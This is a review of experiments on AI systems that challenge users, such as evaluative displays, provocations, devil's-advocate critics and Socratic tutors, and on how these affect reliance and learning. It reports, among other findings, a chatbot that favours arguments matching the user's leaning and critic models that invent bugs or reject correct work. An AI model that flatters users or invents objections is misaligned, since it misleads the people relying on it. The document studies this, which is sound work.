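ArtBot, an assistant for exploring digital art collections, comes close to making the user write the alternative. After a user types an interpretation of a painting, ArtBot might ask whether that interpretation changes if the painting dates from a time of revolution. The user has to contribute a thought before getting more help. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this step a "user-created content gate".

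*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) includes a screen that compares the AI's suggestion with the answer many people would choose. The screen describes Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The first box gives resistance training as the common choice for her, and the second gives pilates as the AI's suggestion. According to the explanation, which covers only the differences between the two, resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The user then picks one of seven exercises.

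*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen that gives the user evidence without a recommendation. The screen lists six facts about a house, such as its age, location and construction quality, and shows how strongly each fact counts for or against each of three price bands (low, medium and high). The user splits 100 points among the bands according to how likely each one seems.

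Few experiments have tested making users write the alternatives themselves, and most have tested alternatives that the system supplies. In a study by Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, medical students who had to generate rival diagnoses gained nothing from it. The WhatIf questions about AI plans also had no measurable benefit.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller argues for evaluative AI on the grounds that people tend to make decisions by narrowing the options intuitively and then looking for points for and against those that remain. A system that recommends one answer and gives reasons for it cuts this process short. Miller instead proposes a system that removes unlikely options, perhaps suggests new ones, and then supplies evidence on whichever option the user wants to examine. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes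 an example in which the system keeps melanoma and two other plausible diagnoses of a skin lesion on the screen and lists the evidence for and against each.

Le and colleagues measured evidence with a quantity called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a fact *x*,

weight = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

If a house's construction quality is four times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, it adds log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". If it is half as common, it subtracts about 0.7. When all the options are equally likely initially, the option with the largest total is the one the model would have recommended. So hiding the recommendation doesn't hide much, because a user who adds up the evidence will arrive at it.

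In the experiment, 302 people judged 12 houses. One group saw the model's choice with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence with the choice hidden, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what turned out to be true, so lower is better.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden choice | Evidence for every band |
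|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Showing evidence for every band produced the best judgments and took no longer. Hiding the choice and showing only the evidence for it worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell what the evidence supported and relied on their own knowledge instead.

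However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with giving a recommendation, showing evidence for every price band lowered overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6.6. By the formula for two-option choices, these changes improve users' accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. With three price bands, that threshold is even lower, because someone who rejects a wrong band can pick another wrong one.

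Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI, using a model that was right in 15 of 20 cases. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. People in the evaluative group clicked two buttons to see the evidence for and against. They had the worst average Brier score (0.230), compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173, the best score, for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences among the five groups could be due to chance, and four estimates per person make a noisy measure, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI does harm, but it does make the gain with house prices look less general.

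Having to click buttons to see the evidence may also have affected the results. Miller wanted users to control what they examine, but only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI named an average of 3.1 characteristics of the individuals, while the evaluative group named 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that the evaluative group left some of the thinking to the AI, which the design is meant to prevent. They may also have named fewer characteristics because they wrote about the AI's evidence instead.

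### A second opinion that disagrees

A simpler way to present an alternative is to show the user another person's answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw predictions from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first of three preregistered experiments, with 428 people, some also saw another person's answers. The researchers had picked that person for agreeing with the AI often (77% of the time), about half the time or seldom (30%).

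All three kinds of second opinion lowered overreliance and raised underreliance, and none measurably changed accuracy. With the people who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12 points and underreliance rose by 6. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews, the drop in overreliance raised accuracy by about 3 points, and the rise in underreliance lowered it by about 4.6.

In the researchers' statistical model, a conflicting answer from someone who usually agreed with the AI cut the chance that people followed the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. So people didn't seem to use the disagreement to work out who was right. Agreement didn't raise their reliance on the AI.

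The advisers were also poor. Their rates of agreement imply that the three sets were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so the AI was more accurate than all of them and one set did worse than a coin toss. The experiment is a reason not to add just any dissenting adviser, but it can't show what a good one would do.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers labelled the same answers as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four versions, accuracy was significantly lower than with no second opinion, and it was unchanged in the others.

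In the third experiment, participants had to press a "Request" button to see a second opinion. Underreliance still rose across the 336 participants, although most never pressed the button. Lu and colleagues then looked at 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from the advisers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no such option. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. Accuracy was 73% and 69% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower overreliance is promising, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and matching on traits such as age and education can't remove the effect of whatever led these people to ask.

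### Explaining why the AI's answer is better than yours

The exercise screen with Natalie is less neutral than a second opinion, because the explanation always supports the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues designed the explanation to correct a mistake the user was likely to make. They trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people working without AI. Software compared the two models' answers on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into prose. The system could therefore address a user's probable answer without making her state it first.

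The analysis included 628 people. Each chose exercises for five fictional characters without help, then for 14 with one kind of support, then for five more without help. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time. The figures below are adjusted for people's scores on the first five characters.

| Support in the middle stage | Right answers afterwards, without AI | Overreliance in the middle stage |
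|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random rival | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted answer did significantly better afterwards than people who saw only the reasons for the AI's choice (0.35 SD). The gap was 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The test followed immediately, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts. Contrasting the choice with the predicted answer also helped more than contrasting it with a random alternative, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09), so it is unclear how much the prediction itself contributed. The comparison with no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored near chance only from the groups that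 had AI.

Showing people an alternative did not improve the decisions they made with the AI. Accuracy was 56% with the predicted alternative and 58% with ordinary reasons, and overreliance was the same. One cause was the study's design. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was also wrong, and usually worse, so it could not lead people from a bad recommendation to the right answer.

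Having people answer first also failed to reduce overreliance in this experiment, although it had done so in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think that explanations are more persuasive when they address a person's own answer, which cancels the benefit of answering first. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted alternative. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

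The contrast with a predicted answer helped people more if they scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to weigh opposing views. They got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Need for cognition, which had mattered for forcing functions, made no significant difference.

### Provocations

Microsoft Research has tried attaching alternatives and criticism to each of the AI's suggestions. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls these short texts "provocations". The prototype helps people draw up a shortlist from a spreadsheet by proposing criteria. If a grants officer wants to favour charities that help children, the AI might suggest ranking applications by how detailed they are. She then reads a warning in a yellow box that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success, which might lead her to look for each charity's past results.

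In one study, 24 people chose either charities to fund or films for a family evening, and half of them saw the provocations. Most of the measured results were null. People who saw provocations produced somewhat more varied shortlists and commented more on the task as they worked, but neither difference was statistically significant. Overall scores for reflection and trust did not differ significantly either. With 12 people in each group, only a very large effect would have been significant.

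One significant result was the opposite of what the provocations were meant to achieve. People who saw them were less likely to report having considered that the AI could be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 without provocations). They also rated the system higher for providing "security". These were two of several dozen items, so both results could be due to chance. The effect is plausible, though, because a tool that criticises its own suggestions appears to have checked them already.

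Participants' impressions were much more favourable. They agreed that the provocations had helped them think critically and had influenced their decisions, and some of their comments while working were convincing examples of this. One participant began to wonder how many people a film's review score was based on, and gave the score less weight. Others were less impressed. One was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and another, who knew the subject, said the provocations only reflected what they already knew.

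Von Davier and colleagues argue that provocations work better when they draw on the relevant field. Besides ArtBot, they built Privy, which takes developers through the privacy risks of a planned AI product. Privy has them judge how relevant and severe each risk is, then presents possible remedies as questions, such as how to encourage people to review their sharing settings. Users of both tools often paused to consider their own views, and some found the questions surprising or engaging.

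Von Davier and colleagues observed 13 people using ArtBot and 12 using Privy. They suggest that generic prompts such as "Why?" would have been less effective, but they say this is speculation, and nobody used a generic version for comparison. Their observations about who resisted may be more useful. Experts sometimes found the challenges condescending, while novices sometimes gave the same system too much authority. Some people expected Privy to write the whole privacy review for them.

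### When the weaker side looks as strong

One objection to forced alternatives is that they can make a settled question look open. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Participants judged claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true. Some saw two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The second paragraph cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited Neptune, and stated that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13.

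The study had 80 participants, 16 for each kind of help. With a single ChatGPT explanation, people judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation reached the right verdict and 35% when it didn't. Showing arguments on both sides reduced overreliance, but accuracy fell to 73% on the claims where the single explanation had been right. Because ChatGPT's single explanations were right 78% of the time, accuracy on the remaining claims would have had to rise from 35% to about 85% to make up for that loss. Overall, people who saw both arguments did no better than people who only read passages from a search, who were right 73% of the time.

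Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a current model is unlikely to make the same mistake about 14 moons. But a better model may not help users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained inconsistencies, and a better model produces fewer inconsistencies when it argues for the false side.

Giving both sides equal space exaggerates weak arguments. A display that grades its evidence, like the one for house prices, is less prone to this false balance because a weak reason looks weak. But grading brings back much of the recommendation that the design was supposed to remove. The grades also come from the model, so they are wrong when the model is wrong. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured the medium band and some counted strongly against the high one.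 Every participant who had to explain their choice picked medium, but the right answer was high.

A chatbot can also favour the user's view in the arguments it selects. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covers 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. So if the manager says she wants to drop her supplier and then asks for the arguments on both sides, she may get a list that looks balanced but favours dropping the supplier. A blind first pass should reduce this bias.

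Access to the underlying evidence seems to protect users better than a second argument does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that adding sources lowered overreliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, whereas explanations increased reliance on both. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants often said they had used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Checking evidence takes longer, though. Si and colleagues' participants needed two and a half minutes per claim with search passages and one minute with ChatGPT's explanation.

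### Whether more options overload people

The experiments give little support to the objection that extra options overload people. Kornowicz found no significant difference in reported workload among the five groups, although people in the evaluative group took 52 seconds per estimate and those who saw only a recommendation took 41. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, and Buçinca and colleagues found none in mental demand.

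Some people may have avoided overload by ignoring some of what was available to them. More than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group left some evidence unopened, and over 60% of the people who could request a second opinion never did. An average workload score doesn't show whether people weighed everything comfortably or ignored most of it.

These tasks were also small. The house-price screen had six facts and three bands, which makes 18 pieces of evidence. The manager would have 48 if she compared eight suppliers on six points each. Under Miller's proposal, the system would reduce that number by removing unlikely options before the user starts, but neither test of evaluative AI included that step.

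## Experiments with critics and devil's advocates

Most of the alternatives in those experiments were prepared before discussion began, whereas a critique agent can respond to the argument a person has just made. Many of the experiments with critique agents involve groups, because psychologists already knew of the devil's advocate, a member who deliberately argues against the prevailing view, as a remedy for groups that agree too early.

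### How a critique agent is built

One line in a prompt is enough to make a language model criticise something. Most of the design work is deciding what the model reads, which position it attacks and when its objections appear.

A critic can only object to what it has read. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave their critic the facts of the case and the opinion it was to attack, and one version also read the whole discussion as it unfolded. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a much narrower critic, which checked AI-written reviews of conference papers without seeing the papers or the original prompts, and without being told that an AI had written the reviews. Such a critic can't defer to the first model, but it also can't tell whether a review misreports the paper.

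The simplest timing rule is a fixed one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, had their critic post after about every eight messages from people. The interactive critic of Chiang and colleagues instead ran through three steps after each message:

1. Decide whether the message analyses the case, asks a question or does neither. Continue only if it is analysis.
2. Decide whether the analysis supports the position under attack. Continue only if it does.
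3. Write one or two sentences that challenge the reasoning.

If the manager's colleagues were discussing her supplier and the critic was set to challenge dropping the supplier, it would object to the remark that three late deliveries make a pattern, but not to a question about the notice period.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that chooses between objecting and other kinds of help. One model scores, from 0 to 100, how useful it would be to send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. The devil's advocate message scores highly when people agree quickly without exploring other options. If the top score exceeds 70, a second model writes that message, and the system discards it if somebody has posted in the meantime.

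A critic can challenge the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. The choice matters because a group can go wrong either by following bad advice from an AI or by its members going along with each other. When the AI and the majority agree, the critic challenges the same position either way. Critics also differ in whether they can reply to what people say or only post their questions once.

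Critics that keep talking tend to repeat themselves. When one did so in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". Lee, Kim and colleagues added a duplicate checker, which turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a new message *a* and an earlier one *b*,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The result is close to 1 when two messages mean nearly the same thing, even if they share few words. The check reduces nagging, but it can't distinguish a stale objection from a good one that nobody has answered.

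### Attacking the AI or attacking the group

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a private prediction and saw an AI model's prediction. The group then discussed the case by text and decided by majority. Some groups had no critic. The others had one of four critics built on GPT-3.5. Each critic argued against either the AI model's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout.

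The researchers deliberately trained the AI model on data that excluded Black defendants with few prior offences. The model was right in 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of other cases, or about 56% overall.

Accuracy improved significantly only with the interactive critic that attacked the AI. The gain was 0.135 SD (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably no more than 7 percentage points, or about half an extra correct decision out of eight. Since the researchers compared four critics with the control group on three main outcomes, one result at *p* = 0.047 could easily be chance. They also found no significant change in how often these groups followed right or wrong advice, so it isn't clear where the gain came from.

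The AI in this experiment was also easy to argue against because it was right only a little over half the time. When there are two possible answers, a critic that always disagrees with the AI argues for the wrong one whenever the AI is right. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the critic would argue for the wrong answer in 19 cases out of 20.

Most of the improvement came on cases that resembled the AI's training data. Accuracy did not clearly improve for the group of defendants missing from that data, where a warning would have been most useful. The critic's prompt contained the AI's prediction but nothing about the data behind it, so the critic had no basis for objecting more strongly in those cases.

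Critics that argued against the majority made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance. None of the four critics had much effect on perceived workload, except that people who had the interactive critic of the AI rated their own performance lower than people in any other version did (4.1 out of 5), although their groups were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful than people without a critic did. Their discussions ran about 200 words longer, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that so much argument left people with some discomfort.

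### The junior member's objection

An AI that argues against the majority might still help a person who privately disagrees with it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, and in one of these tasks an AI argued against the emerging consensus. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards an ambitious one, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide part of her pay.

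With the AI, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained more than seniors. Psychological safety (how safe people feel to disagree) and workload both rose slightly, but neither change was significant.

The larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups, the AI gave counterarguments as before. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion. The AI kept generating its own objections so that the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The juniors' average ratings out of seven come from a manuscript of the study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*.

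| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Fairness of the AI | – | 5.58 | 4.00 |

The larger study seems to include the first one's 12 groups and so not to be an independent replication, because juniors with counterarguments have the same average safety score and spread in both (4.08, SD 2.15). Those 12 juniors scored 3.67 without the AI, so their sense of safety rose a little, contrary to the impression the table gives. The juniors in the rewording groups must then have started at about 4.83, which makes their fall to 3.17 steeper than the table suggests.

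Seniors sometimes ignored the AI in both versions, and the final decision matched their preference 80% of the time. When they ignored an objection the AI had generated, nobody in the group had lost an argument, and the junior had at least heard disagreement from another source. But a junior whose message was ignored after the AI reworded it saw her own argument fail and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. One junior had expected the AI to get her opinion more recognition but ended up "a little intimidated". Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and some thought its wording misrepresented them.

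According to the published abstract, the rewording increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for that is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before and typed only about 130 more characters over a 20-minute discussion. Neither task had a right answer, so the study can't show whether either version led to better decisions.

### Objecting when a group agrees too soon

Córdova and colleagues did use a task with a right answer, in which 138 groups of three had to find the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member privately saw two more, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. The AI could read the discussion but not the candidates' ratings. It addressed either the whole group or each member privately.

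Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded. With either version of the AI, 26 of 46 (56.5%) succeeded, and people reported no extra workload. This gain is much larger than the one Chiang and colleagues found, and it came from an AI that had no information about which candidate was best.

The effect of the devil's advocate is hard to isolate because, in every group that had the AI, the AI could also summarise the discussion and nudge quiet members. The measure also rewarded agreement, since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Groups with the AI were far more likely to vote unanimously, so some of their gain may have come from winning over a last holdout. But groups that shared one AI also mentioned more of the six privately held facts about the best candidate (2.3, against 1.7 without AI), which suggests that their discussions were better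 too.

### Critics for one person

Someone working alone has no majority to resist, but she may be attached to her own plan. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students drafted a new version of a city website where residents report potholes and similar problems. A third then reviewed their own work, a third read guidance on conflicts between the people affected, and a third got objections from an AI agent on behalf of those people. One student proposed merging duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel their efforts no longer counted, and the student changed the design to keep each person's name on the merged report.

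Students with the agent edited 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.5 among those who only reviewed their work. Students with the written guidance edited 1.6, which was not significantly fewer than with the agent, so a good handout may provide much of the benefit. But the guidance seemed to inhibit students, who added 0.8 new ideas, compared with 2.1 for those who reviewed their own work and 1.3 for those with the agent. Han and Martelaro counted changes and collected self-ratings, but no independent judge assessed whether the designs improved.

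The students could also mark ideas as settled, and 11 of the 15 who had the agent did so to shield them from criticism. Several shielded their plan to use AI or a chatbot on the site. Giving people control over a critic makes it easier to tolerate, but they may use that control to protect the assumptions that most need testing.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that builds criticism into each step of a decision based on a long report. The system breaks its reasoning into parts, such as the goal, the assumptions and the consequences, and the user can correct each part before the next one appears. Nine coloured icons rate each part on standards such as clarity, logic and fairness, and pointing at a red icon brings up a specific criticism. The system also searches the report for passages that support or contradict each assumption. It switches off contradicted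 assumptions, but the user can switch them back on.

Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality, a system that criticizes the user's reasoning, and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, a state-of-the-art reasoning model at the time. Raters who didn't know which system a person had used judged the written justifications to be better with Criticality, and participants often preferred it. The study was small, and the researchers, who did the work at Salesforce, were testing their own system. Criticality also offered linked evidence, a table for comparing options and a draft summary, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the criticism.

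A button beside each criticism could undo some of that effect, because it rewrites the weak passage and the user only has to approve the change. A busy person could turn every icon green without thinking about any of the objections. Yet this is roughly what professionals had asked for when Chang and colleagues interviewed them beforehand. Four out of five wanted concrete recommendations, and none wanted provocations.

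### Whether people discount an assigned objector

Nemeth's work on role-played dissent suggests that people will dismiss a critic whose job is to object, and some of the seniors did. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it less credible. A critic instructed to oppose the majority has to change sides whenever the majority does, which makes it obvious that it is playing a role. In the smaller study by Lee and colleagues, one senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

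Chiang and colleagues suggest that arguing against the majority achieved so little partly because it lacked authenticity. But GPT-3.5 was a weak model by current standards and may have argued badly. It sometimes urged groups to consider information they didn't have, and people made fun of it.

The design students reacted differently. Han and Martelaro told them in advance that an AI had generated the criticism, but the students still acted on it. One found the points hard to dismiss "because they have some validity". The agent's objections were specific. The students had no rank to defend and had come to improve a draft. They were still selective, marking about half of the points as useful and a quarter as not useful.

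People can take an assigned objector seriously, but these experiments don't show whether knowing that the objector was assigned weakens the effect, because the seniors and the students differed in their task, their status and the kind of objection they received. A proper test would give all participants the same objections, telling half that the model had instructions to object and the other half that it had formed its view without seeing theirs. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference when they labelled a second opinion as coming from an AI rather than a person, but neither label implied an assigned role.

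### Faults caught and faults invented

People are sometimes right to ignore a critic, because a model told to find faults may report some even when there are none. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model told to name three flaws may name three matters of style. The non-interactive critics in the reoffending experiment had to make three criticisms of every prediction, even a sound one.

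In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. But they invented bugs too, though a person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone.

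Researchers describe this trade-off in terms of precision and recall. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests a model that looks for errors in scientific papers, defines precision as the share of flagged issues that are real mistakes, and recall as the share of real mistakes that the model flags. A critic can raise its recall by objecting to more things, but this usually lowers its precision.

Later critics still have trouble with precision. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that language models reviewing the code for computer chips rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct code. How much this matters depends on how good the work under review is. If the work is right with probability *p*, and the critic rejects a share *r* of wrong work and a share *f* of right work, then

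share of rejections that are justified = (1 − *p*)*r* / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *pf*].

Suppose a critic rejects 95% of an AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 44% of the rejections are justified. If it is right 95% of the time, only 14% are, and a user who has learned to dismiss them is behaving reasonably. As models improve, their critics have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to stay as useful.

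Some remedies are easy to apply. In the chip-code tests, asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. *RTLReviewBench* also recommends combining different models rather than asking the same one several times.

Pairing an AI critic with a person seems to work well, because they notice different things. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors looking for usability problems had a precision of 0.917 and a recall of 0.567. Adding Gemini's findings raised recall to 0.843 and lowered precision only to 0.880. For every 100 real problems, the combined findings would include about 28 more of them and about six more false alarms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar difference in reviews of research papers. AI systems wrote 61% of all the comments, but people wrote 80% of those about a paper's novelty or the paper as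 a whole. An AI critic might therefore challenge the manager's delivery figures but not ask whether the firm should make its own packaging.

*To Err Is Human* measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counting how many the model found, because nobody knows how many mistakes a real paper contains. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the scores may overstate how well the model finds real mistakes. In the chip-code tests, the use of artificial bugs hid how many real bugs the reviewers missed.

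False alarms are harder still to count once a critic is in use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes 392 sessions in which critic models reviewed code and sent it back for changes. In 28% of the sessions, the code went through six or more extra rounds. There was no record of whether each draft was correct, so we can't tell how many of those rounds changed code that already worked. The paper expects the process to correct itself because later drafts converge towards approval. But approval only means that the critic has stopped objecting, and a needless change can break working code.

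## Laboratory experiments on learning

Criticism from an AI can improve a document without making its author better at writing the next one. To find out whether people learn from pushback, researchers have to test them without the AI.

### Why good work can hide poor learning

Suppose a student can solve a share *s* of the problems alone, and the AI solves a share *a* of those she can't. If she hands those over,

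score with AI = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

With *a* = 0.9, a student who can solve 40% of the problems scores 94%. If she practises until she can solve 60%, her score rises by only two points, to 96%. Performance and learning can also move in opposite directions, because the easiest way to raise the score is to let the AI do the work she would have learned from. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice performance by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

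An unaided test removes the AI's contribution, but the results also depend on when the test is given and which questions it includes. A test straight after practice partly measures what is still fresh in memory, which is why rereading at first looked better than recall practice in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) notes that the benefits of practising recall carry over to new tasks only when those tasks require the same relation or principle.

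### A tutor that steps in after each mistake

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared four kinds of feedback in a preregistered experiment with 400 adults in the United States. Participants practised turning descriptions of fences into equations. A screening question had removed 470 people who could already do this. Everyone else attempted three practice problems and got one kind of feedback after each attempt:

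- the correct equation and nothing more
- the correct equation with a general explanation and a diagram
- the same material plus, after a mistake, two or three sentences from a language model about the person's own error
- a conversation with a Socratic tutor run by a language model

In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*. One side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, which left out one whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked how the gate changed the total, the participant left out the whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant reached the right equation, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

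The tutor led people to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Some of this success came from generous hints, such as the last question in the example, which mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening. If six replies had not produced the right equation, the tutor gave it.

The unaided test that followed is better evidence of learning. Three of its questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one about a fence with two gates. Another was about a fence with one side missing, which had appeared in the screening question but not in the practice. A final challenge question combined several features.

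| Feedback | Practised skills | Missing side | Challenge | Practice time (minutes) | Frustration (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.13 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.23 |
| Explanation of own error added | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 3.05 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 2.53 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two explanation groups (0.24 SD, *p* = 0.048), a difference of less than one mark out of nine. The tutor had no measurable benefit on the other two questions, so there is no sign that it taught people anything beyond the skills they had practised. Participants took the test in the same session, after a short questionnaire. Asher and colleagues did not test them again, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts.

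The tutor took longer than explanations, as the researchers had predicted. Contrary to their predictions, people learned more with the tutor and found the session less draining and effortful (0.38 SD). They also found it less frustrating (0.39 SD) and more interesting. The difference in how draining and effortful the session felt was largest among those who had scored lowest at the start, which is evidence against the worry that guiding questions overwhelm beginners.

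Participants liked the tutor much more than those in the meal experiment liked the forcing functions, probably because the tutor gave people another chance after a mistake, while everyone else saw that they were wrong and had to move on. Of those who made a mistake with the tutor, 89% corrected at least one. However, no group had an assistant that would answer on request. People might find the tutor's questions more annoying if they knew that an ordinary chatbot would give them the equation at once.

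The tutor also raised people's ratings of how much they had learned by 0.52 SD relative to the explanation groups, about twice the measured gain on the practised skills.

It isn't clear that the gain was worth six extra minutes. At the other groups' pace, people could have practised two or three more problems in that time. Asher and colleagues expect that the tutor would still be better for beginners if all groups had equal time, but they have not tested this. They also can't say which part of the tutoring helped, because it combined another attempt with smaller questions, personal feedback and an encouraging tone. Software without any AI could send people back to a problem until they solved it. The explanations of people's own errors did need a language model, but they had no measurable advantage over the general ones.

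The tutor started the conversation, which is a useful feature of the design. In a school trial of Khanmigo, a tutor that mostly waits for students to ask for help, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors.

### Learning from an ordinary chatbot

Pushback may be unnecessary if people learn well from ordinary AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use any AI tool and provided a ChatGPT account that did not withhold answers. About two-thirds of this group used AI. All the students then took a short test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

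Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 5.1 points higher on a longer test, on which the others averaged 49.5%. Both gains equal 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. The first essays by students allowed to use AI were not clearly better than the others' essays. Their second essays, written alone, were clearer (0.30 SD) and more relevant to the question (0.26 SD), but the gain in overall quality was not significant.

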